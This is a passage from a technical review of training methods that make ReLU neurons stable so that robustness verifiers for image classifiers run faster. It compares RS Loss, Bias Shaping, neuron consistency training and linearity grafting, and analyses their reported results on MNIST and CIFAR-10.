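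RS Loss can also fall without making any neuron stable. Shrinking a neuron's interval from (−1, 1) to (−0.1, 0.1) lowers the penalty from 0 to −0.757, more than 99 percent of the drop possible before the neuron becomes stable, but the verifier still needs a binary variable for that neuron.

Training can even shrink intervals without changing the network's function, by halving a hidden layer's weights and biases and doubling the weights that lead out of it. This reduces the product l·u in that layer to a quarter, which lowers the penalty for unstable neurons but slightly raises it for stable ones, limiting the benefit. A lower RS Loss is therefore weak evidence of stability, and it is better to count unstable neurons directly, as Xiao and colleagues did.

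Shrinking an unstable neuron's interval can be useful even if the neuron stays unstable, because it reduces the triangle area, −l·u/2. The penalty equals −tanh(1 − 2 × area), which rises with the area, so RS Loss rewards a tighter relaxation as well as stability. However, these two goals can diverge. The intervals (−1, 1) and (−0.1, 10) have the same area and penalty, but the second neuron needs a shift of only 0.1 to become stable. The gradient partly compensates by pushing the second neuron's lower limit upward ten times as hard as the first neuron's.

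### Estimating the bounds during training

RS Loss needs l and u, along with their gradients, for every neuron and every training image. Solving linear programs at each step would take far too long, so Xiao and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which needs only matrix multiplications. The simplest form, which they call naive interval arithmetic, is the layer-by-layer method described earlier. It doesn't account for inputs that neurons share.

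Their improved version cancels some of these shared inputs. Take an input x between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons that compute x + 2 and 2 − x, and an output that adds them up. The naive method gives the neurons ranges of 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, so it gives the output a range of 3 to 5. But both neurons are always active, so the output is (x + 2) + (2 − x) = 4 for every x. The improved method substitutes the formula of any neuron known to be always active, so the two x terms cancel. For all other neurons it keeps the ordinary interval.

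Both methods count too many neurons as unstable, and the naive one is much less accurate in the third layer. Interval arithmetic can label a stable neuron unstable, but never the reverse, so RS Loss misses no unstable neurons. However, it also acts on some neurons that are already stable, which can restrict the network for no benefit.

The improved method uses more memory and time. For a network with d layers, the number of matrix multiplications it adds grows with d². Xiao and colleagues used it for their main networks and the naive method for larger ones. They also trained the smaller networks with the naive method. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, both methods gave a proved share of 94.3 percent. With ε = 0.2, the naive version left more unstable neurons than the comparison network without RS Loss (217 against 198) and had a slightly lower proved share (85.5 against 86.5 percent). The same happened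 with ε = 0.3.

Gowal (2019), in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, also used interval arithmetic, but applied it to the network's final scores and trained the network to reduce the worst difference between them. That method rewards satisfying the specification by a provable margin, whereas RS Loss is computed only from the hidden neurons and uses only the input region of the specification.

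### The first three additions

The main MNIST network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. Xiao and colleagues trained it for 70 epochs on images that PGD had altered to cause mistakes. During the first half of training they raised the size of the allowed changes gradually from 0.01 to ε. They then added the following methods:

- **An ℓ1 penalty.** This adds the absolute values of all the weights to the loss, here multiplied by 0.00002. It pushes many weights to zero or close to it. Xiao and colleagues chose the largest multiplier that did not reduce test accuracy.
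- **Small-weight pruning.** This sets every weight smaller than 0.001 in absolute value to zero.
- **ReLU pruning.** If fewer than 10 percent of training images activate a neuron, its output becomes zero for all inputs. If fewer than 10 percent leave it inactive, it passes its input sum through unchanged.

ReLU pruning is a crude way to create stable neurons. A pruned neuron is linear on every input, so it never needs a binary variable. But pruning changes the network's outputs on the minority of images where the ReLU had been in its less common state.

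The fourth addition was RS Loss, with a weight of 0.00012. The *control* network below has the first three additions but no RS Loss. The table shows the results for ε = 0.1, with averages over the test images.

| Training | Unstable neurons | Solve time (s) | Proved share | Unrefuted share | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,517.9 | 2,970.43 | 19.00% | 96.00% | 19.8% |
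| + ℓ1 penalty | 505.3 | 21.99 | 82.17% | 95.98% | 85.6% |
| + small-weight pruning | 502.7 | 11.71 | 89.13% | 94.93% | 93.9% |
| + ReLU pruning (control) | 278.2 | 6.43 | 91.58% | 94.45% | 97.0% |
| + RS Loss | 101.0 | 0.49 | 94.33% | 94.38% | 99.9% |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others. Verification was so slow that Xiao and colleagues checked only 100 images, with a limit of one hour each, whereas for the other rows they checked all 10,000 test images with a limit of 120 seconds. The mean solve time counts each timeout as the full limit, so the drop from 2,970 to 22 seconds partly reflects the shorter limit. The improvement in the proved share is still real, because the ℓ1 network achieved it with a thirtieth of the time limit per image.

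Xiao and colleagues present the ℓ1 penalty as a way to make weights sparse, but it also cut the number of unstable neurons by two thirds. This is not surprising. The width of a first-layer neuron's interval depends on the sum of its absolute weights, which is exactly what an ℓ1 penalty reduces. The improvement from 19 to 82 percent therefore combines the effects of sparser weights and more stable neurons, and the experiment can't separate them. (They argue that adversarial training already acts somewhat like an ℓ1 penalty, though not strongly enough to make verification practical.)

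Small-weight pruning comes much closer to isolating the effect of sparsity. It barely changed the number of unstable neurons, from 505.3 to 502.7, but cut the mean solve time from 22.0 to 11.7 seconds. Most of this drop came from fewer timeouts. With the ℓ1 penalty alone, the verifier timed out on 13.8 percent of images, which contributed 16.6 seconds to the mean. After pruning, it timed out on 5.8 percent, which contributed 7.0 seconds.

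The unrefuted share also fell by about one percentage point at this step, probably because a faster verifier can complete more refutations as well as more proofs. The undecided share fell by eight percentage points, of which seven went to the proved share and one to the refuted share. The pruned network was not necessarily less robust, since its test accuracy was almost the same (98.99 against 99.00 percent) and it withstood the PGD attack on slightly more images.

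By contrast, ReLU pruning reduced both the number of unstable neurons and the mean solve time by 45 percent. Test accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points.

### What RS Loss added on MNIST

Adding RS Loss reduced unstable neurons from 278 to 101 and made the solve stage 13 times faster. The proved share rose from 91.58 to 94.33 percent, and the whole gain corresponds to a rise in the resolution rate from 97.0 to 99.9 percent. These results don't suggest that the network became more robust. The unrefuted share barely changed, from 94.45 to 94.38 percent, and neither did the share of images that survived PGD, from 95.12 to 95.13 percent.

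The control network's true satisfaction rate lies between 91.58 and 94.45 percent, and the rate with RS Loss lies between 94.33 and 94.38 percent. RS Loss may therefore have lowered the true rate by up to 0.12 percentage points or raised it by up to 2.80. The rise could be large only if the control network fails most of the specifications that the verifier left undecided. Xiao and colleagues trained only one network of each kind, so even a precisely measured difference of a tenth of a point could come from chance variation between training runs.

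The 13-fold speedup applies only to the solve stage. Building the problem took another 9.6 seconds for the control network and 5.0 seconds for the network trained with RS Loss. The two stages together took 16.0 and 5.5 seconds, a speedup of about three. Xiao and colleagues focus on solve times because they reflect the verification task itself, but also report the build times in full.

They also trained networks with other weights on RS Loss. At a weight of 0.0005, about four times the one in the table, the network had 16 percent as many unstable neurons as the control network, and the verifier solved its problems 65 times faster. Test accuracy fell by one percentage point, compared with 0.26 points at the weight they chose. The networks in this series differ only in that weight, so they are good evidence that RS Loss caused the speedup. All of them also had the ℓ1 penalty and both kinds of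 pruning. The paper gives no result for RS Loss alone, so its effect on a network with dense weights is unknown.

### Larger perturbations and CIFAR-10

Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger perturbations on MNIST and with two perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks for 250 epochs and, to save time, used RS Loss only in the last fifth of training.

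| Setting | Network | Test accuracy | Unstable neurons | Solve time (s) | Proved share | Unrefuted share | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | Control | 98.40% | 198.3 | 9.41 | 86.45% | 90.71% | 95.3% |
| | + RS Loss | 98.10% | 108.4 | 1.13 | 89.79% | 89.98% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Control | 97.75% | 160.9 | 11.80 | 77.99% | 83.83% | 93.0% |
| | + RS Loss | 97.33% | 101.5 | 2.78 | 80.68% | 81.70% | 98.8% |
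| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Control | 64.64% | 360.0 | 21.75 | 45.53% | 50.23% | 90.6% |
| | + RS Loss | 61.12% | 234.3 | 13.50 | 45.93% | 47.79% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Control | 50.69% | 665.9 | 82.91 | 7.09% | 33.46% | 21.2% |
| | + RS Loss | 40.45% | 54.2 | 22.33 | 20.27% | 22.74% | 89.1% |

In every setting, the proved share and the resolution rate rose, and the unrefuted share fell. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the proved share rose by only 0.4 percentage points, because the verifier finished more of its proofs but had fewer specifications left to prove. Test accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

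The largest gain was on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, where the proved share nearly tripled. Xiao and colleagues attribute this mainly to faster verification. The two factors support this explanation, since the resolution rate more than quadrupled while the unrefuted share fell by a third. Test accuracy fell by 10.2 percentage points, and the unrefuted share fell by about the same number of points. An image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation counts as refuted, so much of the fall in the unrefuted share may come from such errors.

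The verifier's results can't establish whether the network with RS Loss was more or less robust than the control network. The verifier proved so few of the control network's images robust that the true rate could be anywhere from 7.09 to 33.46 percent. The PGD attack lowers the upper limit slightly, to 31.28 percent, because it found counterexamples for all the other images, including some that the verifier had missed. With RS Loss, the true rate was between 20.27 and 22.74 percent. The change could therefore be anything from a loss of 11.0 percentage points to a gain of 15.7.

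The attack results make it more likely that RS Loss reduced true robustness. The network with RS Loss survived PGD on 26.78 percent of images, 4.0 to 6.5 points above its true rate. If PGD overstated the control network's robustness by a similar amount, that network's true rate would be roughly 25 to 27 percent, higher than with RS Loss. The control network would be the less robust of the two only if PGD overstated its rate by more than 8.5 points. This is possible, since the overstatement can differ between networks, but nothing in the results suggests it.

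A user who needs proofs might still prefer the second network, because 20 percent of its test images are proved robust, compared with 7 percent for the control network. But tripling the proved share did not triple the number of images on which the network is robust. The loss of accuracy was also avoidable at this perturbation size. Xiao and colleagues cite a certified-training result by Matthew Mirman and co-authors with 54.2 percent test accuracy and a proved share of 35.2 percent, though it used a slightly smaller perturbation and only 500 images.

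### Larger networks and slow exceptions

Xiao and colleagues also used RS Loss to train larger networks, which had four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 neurons. Building each problem took between 2.6 and 6.7 minutes on average, so they verified only the first 1,000 test images.

| Setting | Unstable neurons | Solve time (s) | Unrefuted share | Proved share | Proved share, smaller network with RS Loss |
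|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 119.5 | 0.27 | 95.60% | 95.60% | 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 133.0 | 2.93 | 90.40% | 89.10% | 89.79% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 251.2 | 37.45 | 83.70% | 59.60% | 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 196.7 | 29.88 | 51.00% | 41.40% | 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 246.5 | 20.14 | 25.20% | 19.80% | 20.27% |

The large network did very well on MNIST with ε = 0.1, where the verifier settled every image. In the other four settings, its proved share was lower than the smaller network's. The gap was widest on MNIST with ε = 0.3, at 21 percentage points, even though the large network had the higher unrefuted share and withstood PGD attacks more often. Its resolution rate there was only 71 percent, so its proved share may have been lower because the verifier ran out of time, not because the network was less robust.

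The paper gives no verification results for large networks trained without RS Loss, so it doesn't show how much the penalty helped in verifying them. It does show that, for MNIST with ε = 0.1, adding the penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons, counted with naive interval arithmetic, from 836 to 150. Test accuracy fell by only 0.09 percentage points.

The number of unstable neurons predicts solve time poorly when the networks differ in other ways. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the large network had fewer unstable neurons than the smaller one (197 versus 234) but took more than twice as long to solve. Among the smaller networks trained with RS Loss, the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 had 54 unstable neurons and took 22 seconds to solve, while the MNIST network at ε = 0.1 had 101 and took half a second.

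Xiao and colleagues also found that solve times for individual problems correlated strongly with the number of binary variables and with the total number of variables, but some problems with few binary variables still took a long time. They did not know which other properties of a network made these problems hard and left the question for future work. Bound slack and small margins are plausible explanations, since either can force a verifier to branch many times on a small set of unstable neurons, but the experiment measured neither.

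## Later stability methods, compared across verifiers and perturbation sizes

Xiao and colleagues tested RS Loss with one verifier and checked each network only at the perturbation size used in its training. Researchers have since designed other *stabilizers*, training methods intended to make more neurons stable, and have tried them with newer verifiers and at several perturbation sizes. In *Training for Verification* (2024), Xu, Mozumder and colleagues combined three stabilization methods with six ways of estimating stability, and counted each of the 18 combinations as a separate stabilizer. The three methods are RS Loss and two new ones, Bias Shaping and Stable Pruning, which change unstable neurons directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss.

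### Bias Shaping and Stable Pruning

Both methods interrupt training at regular intervals, every 5 to 50 batches of images depending on the network. Bias Shaping then takes these steps:

1. Estimate the limits l and u on every neuron's input sum.
2. List the unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u.
3. Rank them by the smaller of −l and u, which is how far the interval must move for the neuron to become stable.
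4. Select the neurons that need the smallest moves, up to 2 or 5 percent of the unstable ones.
5. If u is closer to zero, subtract u from the neuron's bias. If l is closer, add −l to the bias.

Bias Shaping adds 0.3 to the bias of a neuron with limits (−0.3, 2), which moves the limits to (0, 2.3) and makes the neuron always active. It adjusts a neuron with limits (−0.1, 10) before one with limits (−1, 1), although RS Loss penalizes the two equally.

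The shift also changes the neuron's output on inputs where it was already active, which moves the intervals of neurons in later layers. Each neuron has a single bias for all images, so a shift that stabilizes it around one image can destabilize it around another. Later training steps can also undo the shift, so the method repeats it.

Stable Pruning ranks the unstable neurons by their upper limit u and switches off those with the smallest u by setting their weights and bias to zero. These neurons never output much, so removing them should do little damage, and the rest of the network can adapt as training continues. The paper's illustration doesn't fit this rule. It prunes a neuron with limits −0.2 and 2.2 and gives its distance from stability as 0.2, although the algorithm would rank it by 2.2. That neuron is active on most of its range, and removing it can change its output by as much as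 2.2.

### Estimating stability during training

Every stabilizer needs an estimate of l and u. Xu and colleagues compare two sampled estimators with four that compute bounds:

- **SDD** uses the values that neurons take on the current batch of training images, which training computes anyway.
- **SAD** draws extra points from the boxes around those images and runs the network on them.
- **NIP** is the naive interval arithmetic of Xiao and colleagues.
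- **SIP** passes formulas in the input variables through the network and turns them into numbers only when it needs a bound, so some shared inputs cancel.
- **ALR** uses linear bounds from auto_LiRPA, a software library.
- **ALRo** also optimizes the lines in those bounds, which makes them tighter and much slower to compute.

SAD samples points from a box and can miss the input that flips a neuron, so it can count an unstable neuron as stable. Methods that compute bounds, such as interval arithmetic, can instead count a stable neuron as unstable. SDD doesn't use boxes. It measures only a neuron's range across different images, but a neuron may switch from one image to the next while staying stable in the box around each.

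### A comparison with three verifiers

Xu and colleagues found that existing tools could solve 1,156 of the 1,288 problems from the 2022 verification competition within 30 seconds. A training method can't help much with problems this easy, so they built harder ones. Properties are easy to prove on very small boxes and easy to refute on very large ones, so for each architecture they increased the radius ε until refutations became as common as proofs, then chose five values near that point.

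They used three architectures: M2 and M6, which have two and six fully connected layers of 256 neurons and classify MNIST digits, and C3, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The perturbation radii ranged from 0.012 to 0.020 for MNIST and from 0.0018 to 0.0026 for CIFAR-10. They trained every network with five random seeds and checked it on 50 problems (ten images at five radii) with α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum. This came to 36,450 verification tasks, each with a limit of 300 seconds, 8 gigabytes of memory and one processor core.

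On M2, RS Loss with naive intervals raised the share of stable neurons by 26 percentage points without reducing test accuracy. On M6, RS Loss with symbolic intervals raised it by 55 points. C3 started with very few unstable neurons, and the best method there, Stable Pruning, added about one point. More precise estimators did not reliably do better. With RS Loss, ALRo made training on M2 take more than five times as long, and neither ALR nor ALRo was practical on C3.

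RS Loss also gave the largest gains in verification at unchanged accuracy, with up to 5.92 times as many problems solved. The gains depended heavily on the verifier. MN-BaB already solved all 50 problems for the ordinary M2 and M6 networks, so no stabilizer could raise its count. It did get faster: on M2, RS Loss with naive intervals cut its running time by a factor of 14, and some stabilizers cut it by more than 30 at a cost of about one point of accuracy. (MN-BaB can't handle C3.)

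A problem counts as "solved" here if the verifier either proves or refutes the specification. The count therefore measures how easy the networks are to check and does not measure how often they satisfy their specifications. A stabilizer that made a network less robust could raise the count by turning slow proofs into quick refutations. The MN-BaB results could have given the exact satisfaction rate, because that verifier left no problem undecided, but the paper doesn't report proofs and refutations separately.

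### Neuron behavior consistency

Liu and colleagues do without bounds altogether. They call a neuron *consistent* between an image x and a nearby point x′ if its input sum has the same sign at both, and they want training to maximize the number of consistent neurons at the worst x′ in the box. Ideally, training would minimize

prediction loss(x) − β · min over x′ in the box of (number of consistent neurons)

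where β sets the strength of the second term. If that minimum equals the total number of neurons, every neuron is stable on the box. But a count of matching signs has no useful gradient, so Liu and colleagues replace it with a smooth score:

1. For each hidden layer, list the input sums of all its neurons at x as one vector and those at x′ as another.
2. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way.
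3. Divide by 2 for the layer with the fewest neurons, by 4 for the next smallest, by 8 for the one after that, and so on.
4. Add up the results and subtract the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions at x and x′, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

To find a bad x′, training starts at a random point in the box and takes ten gradient steps that lower this score, returning to the box whenever a step leaves it. The random start is necessary because the gradient is zero at x′ = x, where each cosine is at its maximum.

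The layer weights are larger for smaller layers. In a network with hidden layers of 3,136, 1,568 and 100 neurons, the last layer's cosine has four times the weight of the first one's. Liu and colleagues argue that large middle layers extract complex features and need more freedom. In a small test on CIFAR-10, giving all layers equal weight raised the share of stable neurons from 62 to 67 percent and lowered accuracy from 69.5 to 68.1 percent.

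The cosine is a poor substitute for counting sign changes. Suppose a layer's two input sums are (10, 0.1) at x and (10, −0.1) at x′. The cosine is 0.9998, although one of the two signs differs. If the sums at x′ are (0.1, 10) instead, neither sign changes, but the cosine is 0.02. Large input sums dominate the cosine, while the neurons most likely to switch are often those with small sums.

Training can also exploit this. The cosine between input sums of (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 0.980. Dividing the second neuron's weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten raises the cosine to 0.9998, but the network's function is unchanged and the neuron still switches. Rescaling a whole layer can lower RS Loss but does not affect the cosine.

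The last term of the score rewards predictions that don't change within the box, which is close to what the robustness specification requires. The method therefore trains the network to satisfy the specification as well as to have stable ReLUs, and a higher proved share could come from either.

### Results at different radii

Liu and colleagues compared their method with RS Loss and two kinds of adversarial training, Madry and TRADES. Madry trains on images altered by PGD, while TRADES penalizes differences between the predictions for the original and altered images. They trained each MNIST network for ε = 0.3, then ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 test images at three radii with a limit of 120 seconds. The table gives the results for M1, a small convolutional network.

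| Training | Test accuracy | Proved, ε = 0.1 | Proved, ε = 0.2 | Proved, ε = 0.3 | Stable neurons, ε = 0.3 | Survived PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 99.0% | 96.6% | 89.5% | 29.4% | 6.2% | 93.1% |
| Madry | 98.2% | 95.0% | 86.7% | 35.5% | 40.7% | 83.3% |
| RS Loss | 98.9% | 96.4% | 79.0% | 7.0% | 2.4% | 89.3% |
| Neuron consistency | 98.8% | 97.2% | 92.2% | 60.1% | 47.8% | 91.3% |

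The methods give similar results at ε = 0.1 but differ sharply at ε = 0.3. At the larger size, verification succeeds on about 60 percent of inputs for the consistency network and 29 percent for the TRADES network, while 91 and 93 percent respectively survive PGD. Each network's true satisfaction rate lies between its verified and PGD percentages. The attack results give no sign that the consistency network is more robust, so most of its gain in verified inputs more likely comes from being easier to verify.

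Having many stable neurons did not guarantee proofs. At ε = 0.3, 52.5 percent of the neurons in M3, the largest MNIST network, were stable with the consistency method and almost none were with the other methods, yet the verifier proved nothing for any version of the network. M3 has about 48,000 ReLUs, so about 23,000 were still unstable with the consistency method.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the ranking even reversed for one network. At ε = 0.3, consistency training gave M2 57.4 percent stable neurons and a proved share of 17.4 percent. RS Loss gave it only 12.6 percent stable neurons but a proved share of 30.0 percent, and the mean verification time was shorter. (This M2 is a convolutional network, unrelated to the M2 of Xu and colleagues.)

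The CIFAR-10 networks, trained for ε = 8/255, also show that the benefit depends on the radius. On the smallest network, the consistency method had the lowest share of inputs proved robust among the four methods at ε = 2/255, 42.0 percent against 49.0 for Madry training. At ε = 6/255 it had the highest, 17.0 percent against 9.0 for RS Loss, the next best. Its test accuracy was the lowest, at 51.8 percent against 62.8 for Madry training. At small radii the verifier finishes most proofs anyway, so extra stability can't make up for lost accuracy.

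### Why RS Loss did well in one study and badly in another

RS Loss was the strongest method at unchanged accuracy in Xu and colleagues' study but the weakest in the MNIST table above. The difference in perturbation radius may explain this. Xu and colleagues used radii up to 0.020 on MNIST, which give narrow intervals. At ε = 0.3, the first-layer intervals of the same network are at least 15 times as wide, and RS Loss has almost no gradient for wide intervals around zero.

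Xiao and colleagues nevertheless had good results at ε = 0.3. Their main MNIST network had 4,804 ReLUs and the same layer sizes as Liu and colleagues' M2, which allows a rough comparison.

| Training for ε = 0.3 | Test accuracy | Stable neurons | Proved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS Loss, ℓ1 penalty and pruning (Xiao and colleagues) | 97.3% | 97.9% | 80.7% |
| RS Loss (Liu and colleagues) | 99.2% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
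| Neuron consistency | 98.9% | 53.9% | 47.4% |
| RS Loss, then both together | 96.4% | 66.3% | 79.0% |

The stable shares are only roughly comparable because they come from different bounding methods, but the gap between 80.7 and 3.9 percent is far too large for this difference to explain. Both studies allowed 120 seconds per image, and the newer one used a much stronger verifier. Liu and colleagues say they kept the original settings for RS Loss, but they mention neither an ℓ1 penalty nor pruning for this comparison. If they left these out, the result fits the findings of Xiao and colleagues, whose control network with an ℓ1 penalty and pruning but no RS Loss already had 97 percent stable neurons and a proved share of 78.0 percent. Small weights would have narrowed the intervals enough for RS Loss to work.

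This comparison weakens the case for neuron consistency. The method easily beats RS Loss as tested here, but the older combination had a much higher proved share at ε = 0.3, with accuracy 1.6 points lower. The contrast is just as strong for the large network. Xiao and colleagues reported a proved share of 59.6 percent for a network the size of M3, for which all four methods in the newer study had a proved share of zero.

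RS Loss gained the most from being combined with another method. Liu and colleagues trained with RS Loss alone for 200 epochs, then added their consistency term for another 200. On M2, the share of images proved robust rose by 75.1 percentage points, while the share that survived PGD fell by 4.3 points. On M3, the proved share rose from zero to 38.9 percent. Other combinations did worse. Adding the consistency term to Madry training on M2 lowered the proved share at ε = 0.3 by 0.6 points and the share that survived PGD by 21.6 points.

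### Comparisons at similar accuracy

A less accurate network can be easier to verify, so Liu and colleagues also tuned each method to reach similar test accuracy on CIFAR-10. They started from one ordinarily trained network per architecture, fine-tuned it for ε = 2/255, and checked 200 images at that radius.

| Network | Method | Test accuracy | Stable neurons | Proved share | Survived PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
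| C1 (small) | RS Loss | 69.3% | 60.9% | 44.5% | 56.7% |
| | Consistency | 69.0% | 77.6% | 46.0% | 56.4% |
| C1 (small) | RS Loss | 75.0% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 26.4% |
| | Consistency | 75.0% | 46.3% | 33.0% | 56.1% |
| C3 (large) | RS Loss | 78.0% | 21.9% | 2.5% | 61.2% |
| | Consistency | 77.0% | 80.1% | 25.6% | 66.7% |

In the first pair, the consistency method stabilized far more neurons but produced only three more proofs, 92 against 89. With one random seed per network, those three extra proofs can't be treated as a real difference.

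The second pair shows a large gain, at least partly because the consistency network satisfies the property on more images. PGD found counterexamples for nearly three quarters of images with RS Loss, so that network's satisfaction rate can't be much above 26 percent. The verifier proved the property for 33 percent of images with the consistency network. The gain in the third pair seems to come more from easier verification, since the proved share rose tenfold while the share of images that survived PGD rose by 5.5 points.

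Raising β eventually stops producing more proofs. In a test on C1 with 50 problems, raising it from 3 to 9 increased the share of stable neurons from 61 to 74 percent and lowered test accuracy from 70 to 66 percent. The share of problems proved went from 34 to 32 percent, a difference of one problem. Liu and colleagues also report that their method beats SABR, a form of certified training, but their SABR network for MNIST reached only 89 percent test accuracy. It was probably badly tuned, because the same architecture reached at least 98 percent with each of the four methods in the main comparison.

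### Replacing ReLUs with straight lines

A neuron that computes a linear function needs no binary variable and no relaxation, however wide its interval. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Linearity Grafting*, use this to remove unstable neurons after training:

1. Train the network adversarially.
2. Rank the neurons by the number of images on which each is unstable, and rank them again by importance, measured by the size of the gradient at their output.
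3. Choose neurons that are often unstable but matter little to the network.
4. Replace each chosen ReLU with a·x + b, where every neuron has its own slope a and intercept b.
5. Train the slopes, intercepts and weights together for another 100 epochs.

Removing a neuron is the special case a = b = 0. With a free slope, the neuron can still pass on some information. The changed network contains both ReLU and linear neurons, so the verifier must support this mixture.

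Chen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the first 1,000 test images with a time limit of 300 seconds. The table shows the effect of replacing half the neurons. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. The perturbation size ε is 2/255 except on MNIST, where it is 0.1.

| Data and network | Unstable neurons | Proved share | Survived PGD | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvBig | 31.3 → 5.9% | 0.1 → 82.3% | 97.1 → 92.7% | 99.3 → 98.7% |
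| SVHN, ConvBig | 10.8 → 3.1% | 16.7 → 57.8% | 75.7 → 63.9% | 89.7 → 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15.9 → 5.4% | 37.4 → 50.4% | 62.2 → 58.8% | 80.0 → 74.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B | 19.9 → 6.0% | 0.8 → 38.1% | 60.1 → 46.1% | 76.7 → 60.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 17.8 → 4.3% | 1.3 → 39.1% | 68.1 → 47.7% | 84.9 → 62.2% |

The proved share rose in every row, while accuracy and attack survival fell. On ResNet-4B, for example, the original network's satisfaction rate was between 0.8 and 60.1 percent, and the grafted network's was between 38.1 and 46.1 percent. Grafting may well have made the network less robust, even though it raised the proved share by 37 points.

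Choosing the right neurons mattered more than the free slopes. On MNIST, replacing a random half of the neurons gave a proved share of only 12.0 percent. On CNN-B, setting the chosen neurons to zero gave 48.4 percent, two points less than replacing them with trained lines. Adding a ReLU stability penalty to grafting on CNN-B raised the proved share from 50.4 to 51.9 percent, although the share of unstable neurons rose from 5.4 to 5.7 percent. Test accuracy also rose by about two points, which may account for the extra proofs.

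Replacing only 30 percent of the neurons made verification slower on two of the CIFAR-10 networks. On ResNet-4B, the mean time rose from 46 to 154 seconds, while the share of images verified rose from 0.8 to 24.5 percent. According to Chen and colleagues, the bounds for the original network were so loose on some images that the verifier stopped early. A short mean time can therefore be a sign that a network is too hard to verify.

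### Newer penalties

Work in 2025 and 2026 has moved from counting unstable neurons toward measuring how much each one loosens the bounds. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, still replace ReLUs but choose different neurons. They score each neuron by multiplying the width of its interval by the size of its outgoing weights, then replace the highest-scoring neurons among those that are often unstable. A neuron with a narrow interval or tiny outgoing weights adds little error, even if it is unstable on every image.

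They also propose a penalty based on s = u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle relaxation's upper line. Since s depends only on the ratio of u to l, shrinking an interval from (−1, 1) to (−0.1, 0.1) leaves it at 1/2, whereas the same change lowers RS Loss. They say the penalty is meant to move s toward 0 or 1, where the neuron is stable, but the printed formula, 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²), would push every neuron toward being inactive. Its value is about 0.04 at s = 0, 0.54 at s = 1/2 and 1 at s = 1. This may be a misprint.

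Tsay adds two penalties to the stability penalty described earlier: the total width of the intervals, and the gap between the network's output and its linear relaxation at the training points, which targets bound slack directly. These penalties cut solve times by up to four orders of magnitude compared with networks trained without any penalty, though an ordinary weight penalty might also give some of that speedup. The networks approximate numerical functions inside larger optimization problems, so there are no proved or refuted shares to report.

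### Finding stable neurons during verification

The verifier can do some of this work itself, without changing the network. VeriStable, the verifier of Duong and colleagues, looks for neurons that become stable partway through a proof. After fixing some neurons as on or off, it takes these steps:

1. Write the remaining problem as a mixed-integer program.
2. Rank the undecided neurons, starting with those that have a limit close to zero.
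3. For up to 64 of them, tighten the limit nearer zero with an optimization solver.
4. If the neuron is still unstable, tighten the other limit.

Each neuron stabilized in this way halves the worst-case search that remains, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) also notes.

Duong and colleagues tested VeriStable on 51 hard MNIST problems with a limit of 900 seconds. NeuralSAT, the verifier they built it on, solved 4. It solved 6 when they added a search for stable neurons, and 14 when they instead had it process many branches in parallel. With both additions it solved 38, and with occasional restarts as well it solved 48. The search for stable neurons leaves fewer branches, so parallel processing can cover a larger share of them.

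All the solved problems were proofs and the networks were the same, so the rise from 4 to 48 reflects only a higher resolution rate. α,β-CROWN solved 40 of the same problems and MN-BaB solved 20, but the choice of problems put both at a disadvantage because Duong and colleagues had removed every problem that either could solve within 200 seconds.

### Do stronger verifiers make stability training unnecessary?

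Training for stability might become less useful if verifiers can find more stable neurons on their own, and the MN-BaB results partly support this. Xu and colleagues found that MN-BaB could already solve every problem on M2 and M6, so stabilizers saved time there but did not help it solve more. Stabilizers helped the other two verifiers more, though α,β-CROWN was at a disadvantage because it normally relies on a graphics processor and had only one processor core.

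Tighter bounds alone increase stability much less than training can. In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) replaced interval bounds with bounds from linear programs for 1,080 small networks that approximate functions of two variables. This roughly halved the width of the intervals but raised the share of stable neurons by only 5.5 percentage points on average, compared with the 26 and 55 points that RS Loss added on M2 and M6. Solve times fell to 57 percent of their original values, but the number of problems solved within the time limit barely changed. The comparison with RS Loss is only suggestive, because these networks had to be accurate over a whole domain instead of a small box.

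If a neuron switches between active and inactive within the region, tighter bounds can't make it stable. The verifier can stabilize it only by splitting the region, but training can remove the switch. This is probably why stability training still made a large difference to α,β-CROWN's results on MNIST at ε = 0.2 and 0.3. Better verifiers seem to shift the benefit toward larger networks and radii without eliminating it.

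A stronger verifier could also reverse a comparison. On ResNet-4B, grafting raised the proved share from 0.8 to 38.1 percent, but the PGD results cap the grafted network's share at about 46 percent. The original network, which has 17 points more test accuracy, survived PGD on 60 percent of images, so it might have the higher proved share if a future verifier could finish most of its proofs.

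## Pruning and weight penalties: what changing the weights does to proofs

Stabilizers act on a neuron's input range or replace its ReLU. Researchers have also tried changing the weights directly. They have mostly used pruning, which is a standard way to make networks smaller, and penalties on weight size, which are a standard way to stop a network from fitting noise in its training data. A less common method pushes all the weights in a layer toward the same sign.

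| Change to the network | Terms in the equations | Binary variables | Interval widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove small weights | Fewer | Often unchanged | Usually narrower |
| Remove whole neurons | Fewer | Fewer | Usually narrower in later layers |
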